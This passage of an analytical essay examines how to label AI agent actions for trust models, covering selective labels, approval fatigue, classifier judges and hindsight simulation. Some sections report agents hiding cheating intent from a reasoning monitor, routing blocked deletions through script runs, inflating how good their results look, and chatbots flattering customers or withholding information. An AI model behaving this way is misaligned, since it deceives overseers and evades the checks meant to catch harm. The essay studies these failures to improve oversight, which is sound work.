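Whether an action is labeled harmful depends on the harm it did before it was rolled back, and any harm that remains afterward helps to estimate how severe the harm was. The rollback shouldn't count against the action if the reason was a change of mind or a fault in another action. If the action was rolled back as a precaution or because someone expected harm, its outcome is unknown, and reviewers can estimate it. Each field in the rollback record should allow "unknown" as an answer, because otherwise people will enter "none" when they haven't checked.

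The person who performs the rollback should give the reason at the time, because Nam and colleagues had to discard thousands of reverts that nobody had properly explained. Every action also needs a record of whether it could be undone, including the actions that nobody rolls back. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether nobody rolled back an action because it caused no trouble or because it couldn't be undone.

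## What happens when the trust model decides which actions run?

A blocked action leaves no evidence of its effects, unlike an action that someone rolled back. When a trust model decides which actions run, it also determines which outcomes it can learn from, so its mistakes affect the data that developers would use to correct it.

### Blocked actions have no outcome

The best-known version of this problem comes from bail decisions, the main example in *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). Court records show whether a released defendant came back for the hearing, but nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have. Judges also tend to release the defendants who seem less risky, so a model that predicts well for released defendants may predict badly for the rest.

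A developer who wants to know whether a new trust model could safely allow more actions has the same difficulty, because the old model blocked those actions. According to *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), the core problem in evaluating such systems is that the data come from the decision process people are trying to improve.

Human approvals cause the problem too. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained on observed outcomes estimates the risk among cases that someone accepted, which can be very different from the risk among all cases. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 branch deletions and the user refuses 50, of which 20 would have done harm. Of the 950 that run, two do harm, so the trust model learns a risk of about 0.2%. If the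 developer then stops asking the user because deletions look safe, every deletion in a similar batch of 1,000 will run and about 22 will do harm, or 2.2%. The user may have refused some deletions because of something the log leaves out, such as a colleague still working on the branch.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two conditions to measure performance exactly from selected outcomes. The choice of what to allow must depend only on recorded information (apart from chance), and every kind of case must have had a real chance of being accepted. Human approvals often fail the first condition. A trust model acting alone meets it because it decides from its recorded inputs, but a fixed threshold fails the second condition because it blocks every action above it.

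Lakkaraju and colleagues address part of the problem with a method they call contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. For agents, suppose a lenient operator allows 90 of every 100 actions and a strict one allows 70. The developer takes the lenient operator's 90 and has the trust model remove the 20 it considers riskiest. The remaining 70 all have outcomes, so the developer can compare their harm rate with that of the strict operator's 70. The comparison is fair only if both operators receive similar actions, and it doesn't cover the ten that even the lenient operator blocked.

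For cases that experts almost always reject, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' verdict as the label. They tested this on records from a child maltreatment hotline, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The outcome, whether the child was placed outside the home within two years, is known only if a worker decided to investigate. On the real data, adding the expert labels made little difference, probably because workers confidently rejected few calls. In a partly simulated version with many confident and correct rejections, the model trained only on observed outcomes did very badly on the rejected cases. Testing it only on the observed cases did not reveal this weakness.

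A developer could label every attempt to wipe a production database as harmful, even though no operator has ever let one run. That seems sensible when operators refuse because they know the danger. But if they all refuse a harmless command because its name looks alarming, labeling it harmful would teach the trust model the same mistake.

### How early mistakes become permanent

Suppose a kind of action does harm 1% of the time but happens to do harm once in its first five runs. Its recorded harm rate is 20%, so a trust model that blocks anything above 10% will block it. The action then no longer runs, so its recorded rate stays at 20% indefinitely. If the action had kept running, the recorded rate would have been about 1.2% after 500 runs. The chance of at least one harm in five runs is only 4.9%, but an agent with 1,000 such kinds of action would lose about 49 of them this way.

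A wrongly trusted action keeps producing evidence, but the trust model will correct itself only if people notice enough of the harm. An action that does harm 10% of the time has a 59% chance of doing none in its first five runs, and may be trusted as a result. If people notice 90% of the harm it does after that, its recorded harm rate will rise towards 9% and the trust model will correct itself. If they notice only 5%, the recorded rate will settle at 0.5%, and a trust model that asks the user only when the rate is above 1% will keep allowing the action.

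Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out when to keep accepting cases whose record looks poor. His model treats all cases as alike. Each success brings a reward, each failure brings a loss, and a rejection brings neither reward nor information. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is to stop accepting once the estimated success rate falls below a threshold. The threshold starts low and rises as evidence accumulates, because early evidence can improve many later decisions. If the goal is instead the long-run average reward, the best policy never stops accepting completely, however bad the record looks.

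A trial can be worthwhile even if it loses time on average. Suppose running an action without asking saves one minute, each harm loses ten minutes, and before any runs the harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. After one harm in five runs, the chance that the rate is 1% is only about 10%. Running the action another 20 times would lose 16 minutes on average. But if the developer then allows it only when all 20 runs are harmless, the expected gain over the next 1,000 uses is about 67 minutes.

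This depends on the harm being minor. If harm means losing a day's work, even a 1% harm rate is too high, and there is nothing to gain from the trial. Developers can sometimes run a dangerous action on a copy of the system instead. Asking the user also provides more evidence than blocking, because the actions the user approves still run, although their outcomes have the bias described above.

### Retraining on the model's own selections

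Developers usually retrain a trust model as new outcomes arrive. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can make a model's errors much worse instead of gradually fixing them. Performative prediction studies models that change the population they make predictions about. For example, applicants may respond to a lender's model by changing whatever it measures. But in the paper's simplest example, retraining makes errors worse even without such a reaction.

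In terms of agents, suppose that 10% of actions are file edits and 90% are test runs, and that all of them are safe. The trust model has a single feature, x, which is 1 for an edit and −1 for a test run, and a single adjustable number, θ, between 0 and 5. It estimates the probability that an action is safe as

1 / (1 + e^(−θx)),

and allows the action if this is at least 50%. With θ at 0, both kinds get 50% and both run. With θ even slightly above 0, edits run and test runs don't.

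Training uses the standard log loss, which for a safe action is minus the natural logarithm of the estimated probability that it is safe. Once the model starts blocking test runs, only edits are observed, and all of them are safe. Raising θ always reduces the loss on edits, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum of 5. The model then estimates a 99.3% probability that an edit is safe and a 0.7% probability that a test run is safe.

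| | θ = 0 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the actions that ran (edits only) | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| Average loss on all actions | 0.69 | 4.5 |

The model looks nearly perfect to the developer, but it rates 90% of the agent's safe actions as almost certainly dangerous. Training would have chosen θ = 0 if it had used outcomes for every action. The example is artificial, because a model with one adjustable number and no constant term can't rate both kinds of action as safe. A more flexible model could, but training on only the observed outcomes wouldn't teach it to.

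The remedy is to keep blocked actions in the training data, since their features are known even though their outcomes aren't. For each blocked action, the developer sets lower and upper limits on the probability that it is safe. These limits can be 0 and 1 if nothing is known. For blocked actions, training uses a worst-case loss that is at least as large as the expected loss for any probability within those limits. For actions that ran, it uses the ordinary loss.

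In the example with limits of 0 and 1, this method gives a θ of about 0.1 instead of 5. The estimated safety is 53% for edits and 47% for test runs, so the model no longer gives a confident estimate for actions that have never run. It still blocks test runs because 47% is below the threshold.

Valdrighi and colleagues also prove a result for populations that do react to the model. With every label available, and under certain conditions on the loss, repeated retraining converges to a stable model as long as the population doesn't react too strongly. Each round multiplies the distance to that stable model by at most some factor η below 1. Let κ be the largest difference that missing labels can make to a single round of the robust method. The method then ends up within a distance of

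κ / (1 − η)

of the stable model. If η is 0.5 and κ is 0.1, for instance, the distance is at most 0.2. They don't prove that the method settles on a single model. The bound on κ shrinks when the model blocks fewer cases or the limits are tighter.

Similar cases that did run can tighten the limits. If 90% of edits in one folder are safe, and the developer knows that the rate in a neighbouring folder is within ten percentage points of that, the limits for the neighbouring folder are 80% and 100%. In a simulation of lending with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this kind of reasoning narrowed the average gap between the limits to about 0.08. The robust method also ended closer to the model trained on every label than any of its competitors did.

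But Valdrighi and colleagues gave the method the true value for how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants. They acknowledge that accepted cases alone can't reveal this value when the model uses a fixed threshold. In a further experiment, they estimated it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants, so the method still needed some evidence from people the model would have turned away.

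### An approval gateway that learns when to ask

A system that asks the user about doubtful actions seems to avoid much of this, because it collects the labels it lacks. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) describes such a system, a gateway between an agent and its tools. When the gateway asks about an action, a supervisor answers "approve" or "deny" before the action runs. These answers are the gateway's labels, so it learns what the supervisor would accept, which may differ from what is safe.

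In the gateway's model, every combination of action and context has a hidden score, and a higher score makes approval more likely. The gateway estimates these scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that infers an unknown function from scattered observations and is less certain further from them. Two actions count as close if they use similar tools in similar contexts at around the same time. Approving a write to one folder therefore raises the estimated score for writing to a neighbouring folder, and older answers gradually count for less.

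If the estimated score has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the predicted probability of approval is

Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gateway allows the action if this probability is above an upper threshold, blocks it if it is below a lower one, and asks otherwise. With a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability is 91%. If the standard deviation is 3, because the gateway has seen few similar actions, the same mean gives only 68%. An upper threshold of 90% would allow the first action and send the second to the supervisor.

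No public dataset follows one supervisor's decisions over a whole project, so Ou tested the gateway on a simulated supervisor. The simulation had 18 tools, eight levels of sensitivity and seven types of task. The supervisor grew more permissive over time, then abruptly lost trust halfway through. Each run had 1,500 decisions: 560 for learning, 490 for validation and setting the thresholds, and 450 for a final test. The table gives averages over six runs and includes a simpler learner that treats every tool separately.

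| | Gateway, validation | Separate tools, validation | Gateway, test | Separate tools, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided without asking | 68% | 100% | 64% | 93% |
| Accuracy of those decisions | 97.3% | 68.8% | 99.7% | 70.5% |
| False-allow rate | 2.4% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

A false allow is an action that the gateway let through although the supervisor would have refused it. The simpler learner's false-allow rate was barely higher during validation, so most of its extra mistakes must have been needless blocks. The gateway also decided correctly 98.7% of the time on a kind of file write that it had never referred to the supervisor, compared with 66.7% for the simpler learner. It referred 508 of the 940 actions in validation and testing to the supervisor, which is a useful saving but well short of the target of deciding 85–90% of actions without referral.

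With the same number of questions, asking only about uncertain actions led to 76.5% accuracy, while asking about randomly chosen actions led to 78.4%. The gap is small and noisy, but asking about uncertain actions did no better even when the supervisor's preferences never changed (80.6% against 83.9%). Ou's explanation is that once the gateway becomes confident about a group of actions, it stops asking about them, so it gets no answers that could show it was wrong or that the supervisor has changed their mind.

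A supervisor might approve 100 writes to a folder that later becomes part of a public website. They would now refuse such writes, but the gateway doesn't ask about them. It gives old answers less weight over time, but this alone doesn't make it ask again. Ou suggests choosing questions partly by how long ago the gateway last asked about similar actions.

Outcome labels would solve part of this problem. Actions that the gateway allows would keep producing outcomes without anyone having to ask for them, so a harm that someone notices could still change the gateway's later decisions. Actions that it blocks would produce no outcomes to label.

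### Less supervision, fewer recorded harms

The main reason to trust an action is so that people can stop checking it. But checking is also how people notice harm, so detection is likely to fall most for the actions the model rates as most trustworthy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to consider automatic approval for any type of action that users always approve. This interrupts users less, but it also removes the prompt that would have made them look at the action.

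Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions a month, and every month 2% of them do harm. Reviewers catch 80% of the harm in the actions they check, and 10% of the harm in the rest is discovered some other way. Each time the recorded harm rate falls, the developer cuts the share of actions that people review.

| Month | Share reviewed | Harmful actions | Detection rate | Recorded harms | Recorded harm rate |
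|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 200 | 80% | 160 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 50% | 200 | 45% | 90 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 20% | 200 | 24% | 48 | 0.48% |
| 4 | 5% | 200 | 13.5% | 27 | 0.27% |

The developer might have made the first cut just to save time, but each month's figures then seem to justify another cut. The recorded harm rate falls by 83% although the agent is as dangerous as before, and the number of unnoticed harms rises from 40 to 173. Even if the true harm rate had risen to 3% by the fourth month, the recorded rate would have been only about 0.4%, and the developer would still have seen a large improvement.

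The developer could avoid this mistake by calculating the harm rate among reviewed actions only. If reviewers choose actions at random, they will find harm in about 1.6% of them every month, however few they check. In the fourth month that means eight recorded harms in 500 reviews, which is a noisy but unbiased estimate. The calculation fails if reviewers pick actions that look suspicious, because the rate will then depend on which ones they pick.

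Supervision can also become concentrated in the wrong places. Wei mentions predictive policing, where police discover crimes only in the areas they patrol and the model then sends them back to the same areas. Suppose two of an agent's tools do equal harm, but one happens to have more recorded harms in the first month. If reviewers then concentrate on that tool, they will find more of its harms and fewer of the other's, and their choice will seem justified by the labels.

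Some evidence suggests that people pay less attention as they rely more on AI. At the software company He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as AI came to write most of the code. The study didn't measure how many harms reviewers would have caught, so it can't show how far the detection rate fell.

### When the agent learns from the labels

So far the agent has behaved the same way whatever the labels said. But developers may also use the labels to train the agent, for example by rewarding it for finished tasks and penalising it for recorded harm. If each recorded harm costs C points, the average penalty per action is

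C × h × d.

The agent can halve this penalty either by doing half as much harm or by doing the same harm where people notice half as much of it, and the training signal is the same in both cases.

Suppose one way of working does harm in 1% of actions and people notice half of those cases, while another does harm in 3% and people notice a tenth. The recorded rates of harm are 0.5% and 0.3%, so training will favour the second way of working, which does three times as much harm. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated office tasks, for instance, an agent that made a dangerous booking had done what the user asked and usually gave no warning. Outcome labels based on user complaints would probably have rewarded the booking.

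*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) provides the theory behind this concern. It analyses what happens when developers train an agent on the judgements of people who see only part of what it does, a condition called partial observability. The agent learns to maximise how good its behaviour appears, and the paper proves that under certain conditions this leads to deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes its results look better than they are. In overjustification, it puts more effort into making a good impression than the impression is worth. For example, a coding agent might run lengthy checks mainly because reviewers like to see them.

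Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used a second language model as a monitor, which read an agent's reasoning and flagged attempts to cheat on coding tasks, then made the monitor's verdict part of the agent's reward. A moderate amount of this training improved the agent's behaviour. With too much, the agent still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning, so the monitor missed the cheating. This shows that training an agent against an imperfect detector can make the detector less effective. The experiment doesn't show how quickly an agent trained on outcome labels would learn to do unnoticed harm, because its labels came from a monitor and concerned cheating.

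An agent trained to avoid blocks can also make the record of allowed actions misleading. Suppose the trust model blocks direct deletions but allows script runs, and 0.5% of 1,000 script runs do harm. If the agent learns to carry out 200 deletions through additional script runs, and 10% of those do harm, the harm rate for script runs will rise to about 2.1%. The old record of script runs was accurate, but it doesn't include these deletions. If people rarely check what scripts do, the new labels may not show the change either.

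Judging a newly trained agent by the labels used in its reward would be unwise. A fall in recorded harm is more convincing if it also appears in a check not used in training, such as a random audit.

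## Are judgements made before the action better labels?

Judgements made before the action avoid several of the problems with outcome labels. They are available immediately, even for actions that never run. Luck doesn't affect them either, because a reviewer who sees that the agent never checked who uses the branch can call the deletion dangerous even if the branch turns out to be abandoned. Prior judgements can also cover harm that nobody would notice later. If a command opens a salary folder to the whole company, nothing breaks afterwards, but a reviewer can see from the command who will get access.

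All of this depends on the reviewer being right, which two rates measure. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions a reviewer refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions they refuse. The catch rate plays the same role for prior judgements as the detection rate d does for outcome labels, but it is easier to measure because a developer can show reviewers plainly dangerous commands and count the refusals.

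### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless.

To find out how carefully people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved. The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to work out the full two-by-two table of their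 decisions.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is known as approval fatigue. Fatigue may not explain all of it, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

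Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had nothing at stake because they weren't working on their own projects, and someone whose own production database is at risk may read more carefully. A classifier that blocked every command would have a perfect catch rate, so the false-alarm rate matters too, but Anthropic doesn't give one from this study.

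But human approvals would make poor labels even if people at work were several times more careful than the testers. Suppose that 1% of prompts are for dangerous commands and that users refuse 3% of all prompts for various reasons, such as wanting the agent to do the job another way. If users catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands, they refuse about 14 and approve 86 in every 10,000 prompts. An approved command then has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, only slightly below the 1% for all commands, and a refused command has about a 4.5% chance. If users caught 50%, an approved command would still have a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, and five in six refused commands would still be harmless.

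Some approvals in a log don't involve a judgement. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows certain shell commands. Most of these rules cover a whole programming language, such as any command that starts with "python", which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. A developer who uses approvals as labels needs to know whether a person saw the prompt or an earlier rule allowed the command.

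Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. This suggests that people pay more attention when the agent asks less often and about more at once. It doesn't make a rejected plan a good safety label, since the user may have rejected it only because they thought it was bad engineering.

#### Experienced users

A study that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that users' approval habits change with experience. According to jc-aiwiki, an online collection of notes on AI, automatic approval rises from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. Interruptions also rise, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* likewise reports that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something seems unusual.

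Growing trust isn't the only possible explanation. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, points out that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may just be changing a setting they never liked.

Either way, experienced users judge fewer actions before they run. An interruption may come after several actions have run, and it doesn't necessarily show which one the user objected to. If the developer labels everything the user didn't interrupt as safe, the labels will depend on what the user happened to notice, as outcome labels do.

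### Model judges

Fatigue doesn't affect a model, and in the tester study the classifier's catch rate stayed the same however long the session was. The flagged sessions that Anthropic re-graded also favour the classifier. Of those in which users approved commands by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as production damage, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users choose their own mode and may do so based on the work they are doing. Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so they would change if the pipeline flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

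Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's prose and the tool results. The agent therefore can't get a branch deletion approved by writing that the branch is unused. But the classifier also can't check whether the agent looked up the name of a job it tries to cancel or made it up.

OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, have similar systems, both called Auto-review. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can affect. When Codex asks to act outside the sandbox, a second agent decides whether to allow it (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Cursor's classifier can open files before it decides, because whether a command that runs a script is safe can depend on what the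 script contains (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*).

All three developers had to build a set of labelled actions to test their judges. Each used real traffic for the ordinary actions and wrote at least some of the dangerous ones itself.

| Developer | Ordinary actions | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 real tool calls by employees; 0.4% wrongly blocked | 52 real overeager actions, 17% missed; 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, 5.7% missed |
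| OpenAI | Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved; 99.1% approved | Synthetic overeager actions; 90.3% caught |
| Cursor | 6,122 labelled rows from about 12 hours of internal sessions | Synthetic cases, such as reading secrets or changing production data; no catch rate published |

#### Why developers wrote the dangerous cases by hand

Serious dangers are too rare to collect in large numbers. If one action in 10,000 is seriously dangerous, a random sample of 6,122 actions has a 54% chance of containing none. Collecting 1,000 dangerous examples would take about ten million actions, and someone would have to recognise each danger. Anthropic says its set of real cases has only 52 entries because the agent has to try something dangerous in a real session, and then somebody has to capture and label it. With so few cases, the 95% interval around the 17% miss rate is roughly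 9% to 30%.

Trębacz and colleagues likewise report that dangerous situations are too rare in OpenAI's internal traffic. In their illustration of a typical 10,000 actions, 720 need review and the reviewer denies seven.

Synthetic cases solve the shortage, but they test only dangers that somebody thought of. They may also be easier than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of the synthetic cases and 17% of the real ones, although these rates aren't directly comparable, because the synthetic cases were all attempts to leak data and the real ones involved agents overstepping their instructions. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" without meaning that the agent could overwrite the branch's history.

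Whoever writes a synthetic case also decides that it is dangerous, and others may disagree. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer caught 99.3% of prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say the reviewer mostly let the extra cases through because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed, so some of the misses may be labelling errors.

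The labels for ordinary actions are also less reliable than they look. OpenAI's 99.1% measures how often the reviewer approved commands that users had already approved. If those users missed dangers as often as Anthropic's testers did, the reviewer may have been right to stop some of the remaining 0.9%.

Verdicts can also go out of date. Gomes and McPeak had to relabel their cases whenever Cursor changed its list of forbidden behaviour. Outcome records don't go out of date in this way, because a policy change doesn't alter whether a colleague lost work. Gomes and McPeak also ran the same case repeatedly, and if the classifier allowed it six times and blocked it four, they usually found that the policy or prompt was too vague.

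#### What a model's verdict is worth as a label

A test set with 10,000 ordinary calls and 52 dangerous ones doesn't reveal how common danger is, so the error rates have to be combined with an assumption about that. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and auto mode's classifier has a 0.4% false-alarm rate and misses 17% of the dangers. Of 100,000 actions, it would treat them as follows:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Dangerous share |
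|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| Allowed | 17 | 99,500 | 0.02% |

So "allow" would be a good label, because it reduces the risk about sixfold, but "block" would be wrong about five times in six. Wrong blocks are acceptable when the classifier is running, because the agent usually only has to try again. They are much worse in training data, because a trust model that learns to treat the blocked actions as proven dangers will also learn the classifier's caution, and there will be no outcomes to correct it.

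### Can a judge learn from its own verdicts?

Model verdicts are easy to collect by the million, so a judge could learn from its own past verdicts. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested this with a judge that can look up earlier cases before it decides. It focuses mainly on commands that are harmless or malicious depending on their purpose. For example, an engineer reading a password to fix a broken service may type the same command as a thief stealing it.

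Reusing the verdict on the most similar earlier case was only about 58% accurate for these commands, close to chance, because the closest match to an attack is often its harmless counterpart. Yang therefore gave the judge the earlier cases as evidence and had it make a new decision. He tested this on 98 actions with different collections of stored cases.

| Stored cases available to the judge | Stored cases that are correct | Accuracy on new actions |
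|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70% |
| The judge's own verdicts, unchecked | 70% | 72% |
| Verdicts on which two judges agreed | 97% | 84% |
| Cases with the annotators' answers | 100% | 79% |

Storing unchecked verdicts barely helped the judge, and in one category the judge got slightly worse because it looked up its own past mistakes. Requiring a second judge to agree with each verdict helped a great deal.

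A simple model explains why agreement works. Suppose two judges are right with probabilities a and b, make their errors independently, and can only say "safe" or "dangerous". The share of their agreed verdicts that are correct is then

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

The first judge was right 70% of the time, and the second scored about 85% on Yang's full test set. At those rates, the two should agree in 64% of cases and be right in 93% of those. Yang observed agreement in 62% of cases, with 97% of the agreed verdicts correct. His judges had four verdicts to choose from, so they could both be wrong and still disagree, which may explain the higher accuracy.

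The assumption of independent errors is doubtful because both judges were Anthropic models. If a shared blind spot made both wrong on the same 10% of actions, with the same overall accuracy, only about 86% of the agreed verdicts would be correct. Each of these shared mistakes would enter the memory as a confirmed case.

Requiring agreement also discards the disputed verdicts, 38% of the total here, rather than correcting them. By Yang's figures, only about a quarter of the discarded verdicts were correct. Discarding them keeps errors out of the memory, but the judge then learns nothing from the cases it finds hardest.

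These results are preliminary. Yang, the study's only author, also built the system. He used a curated set of actions, more than half of which were attacks, and tested only one rule for admitting cases. The judge did better with agreed verdicts than with the annotators' own answers (84% against 79%), so differences of a few points may be noise in a sample of 98. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the annotators' labels, and none of the actions ran, so the study can't show how many would have done harm.

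### The case for hindsight

Another weakness of prior judgements is that the agent can influence them. For instance, a shop's chatbot can get a good rating by telling customers what they want to hear, because customers rate the conversation before they find out whether the advice was right.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing evaluators the consequences first would solve this. A chatbot advises a customer who is choosing between three products and needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution on a television. In ordinary training from feedback, an evaluator compares two conversations and picks the better one. In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), a language model first simulates what happens next. The evaluator chooses only after the simulated customer has bought a television and learned whether it has 8K resolution. In training, the evaluator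 was also a language model.

Liang and colleagues also scored how well the customer did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. With immediate feedback, one chatbot's average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average score fell to −0.71. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but customers scored 0.18 on average.

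They then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome. A developer relying on those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the one that served its customers much better.

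The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. Customers still scored 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes instead of a model ten times larger. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulation can be wrong, but the chatbot can't bias it in its own favour, because what it tells the customer doesn't affect the simulated facts.

They also show that longer simulations bring the evaluator's comparison closer to the truth. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward at any step varies by at most R, stopping after N steps causes an error of at most

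γ^(N + 1) × R / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, this is about 3.1 after ten steps but 0.05 after 50. The error shrinks because the formula gives distant consequences little weight. That is reasonable when the consequence is a disappointing television, but not when it is salary data leaking a year after an agent exposed it.

#### Guardrails trained on simulated outcomes

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the same idea to something closer to a trust model. Their guardrail, ReGuard, watches another agent's actions and replaces the ones it considers unsafe. It learns from a simulator that measures a safety margin ℓ at every moment, such as the distance from a car to the nearest obstacle. A negative margin means failure. The guardrail estimates

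V = max over future actions of (min over time of ℓ),

which is the smallest margin that will ever occur if everything from now on goes as well as possible. If the best available steering would still bring the car within two metres of an obstacle, V is 2. If V is negative, a crash has become unavoidable, even if the car hasn't yet hit anything.

In simulated driving, judgements made before the action worked well as training labels when the judge was good enough. Pandya and colleagues trained a driving policy on verdicts about each action from a controller that knew the car's exact position, and it got the car safely to its goal in 81.9% of runs. ReGuard, which learned from outcomes, succeeded in 77.3%. A policy trained on a language model's verdicts succeeded in only 44.4%. The general-purpose models that Pandya and colleagues tried as judges were mostly poor at predicting crashes, though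 newer ones may do better.

They also trained a conventional guardrail that counted an action as safe if the next step didn't cause a crash. Even with a way to recover, it barely improved the success rate, because the crash was already inevitable by the time it raised an alarm. This is the observation-window problem described earlier, with a window of one step.

ReGuard flagged only 56% of the actions that it would have failed to recover from. The other test that resembles an office agent's work was also very small. ReGuard had to keep a shopping cart under $50 and succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same number as GPT-4o without special training.

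#### How far a simulator solves the detection problem

A simulator detects every harm its designers defined. In the driving tests, the program calculates the distance to each obstacle, so it records every collision and d is effectively 100%. For harms the designers didn't define, d is zero. A simulator can also run actions that a trust model would block in real life, or that nobody could undo.

Let c be the share of real harm that the simulator's definition covers. A trust model trained in the simulator will then learn a harm rate of

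c × h,

which has the same form as the recorded harm rate d × h. Running builds on a copy of a repository, for example, reveals failed builds but not a colleague's lost work. If failed builds account for half of the harm, the trust model will estimate half the true risk.

In the shopping experiments, for example, one customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and both a $950 model and a $770 model had them. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and learned that it had the right racks, but the simulation didn't reveal what the other models offered, so the customer never found out that the $770 model had them too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that limited hindsight can still encourage a chatbot to withhold information in this way.

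Even so, c is easier to deal with than d. The developer can read the simulator's list of harms, add a missing one and run the old actions again, but nobody can go back and notice what people missed last month. Somebody still has to think of the missing harm, though. Pandya and colleagues describe reliable safety signals from simulators as an open challenge for many kinds of agent. For example, whether a colleague will need a branch can't be calculated with a simple formula, as a car's distance from a wall can.

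### Which label suits which action?

Outcome labels are best for common actions whose harm soon reaches someone who will report it, such as file edits that break a build. A large number of outcomes can show whether a command's risk is 0.1% or 0.3%, which no reviewer could tell from reading the command.

Prior judgement is usually the only evidence about actions that the trust model blocks, actions that nobody can undo, and actions that harm people who won't notice. A model given the salary folder's access list will be a better source of that judgement than a user answering their fiftieth approval prompt. Most blocked actions may be harmless, so the developer should store the model's verdict as a probability, along with the version of the policy it applied.

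Human judgement is most useful for finding out what the user wanted, which was the classifier's main difficulty in the cases it missed. The user can reliably say whether "clean up old branches" includes the shared ones, while neither a simulator nor a week without complaints can settle this. The agent should ask before it starts, when the user is still likely to read the question.

Simulated outcomes suit actions whose effects software can reproduce, including a database migration that the developer can run on a copy.

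Sometimes a verdict and an outcome disagree. If the judge labelled a deletion dangerous and it turned out to be harmless, that one run is little reason to overrule the judge. But if the judge allowed a deletion that destroyed a colleague's work, the developer should add the case to the judge's test set, which has few examples of real danger.

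## How can missed harms be measured?

Developers can't measure the detection rate, d, of outcome labels from the labels alone. They can get the other information they need by searching an agent's past actions for unreported harm, much as hospitals review patients' charts.

### Random audits

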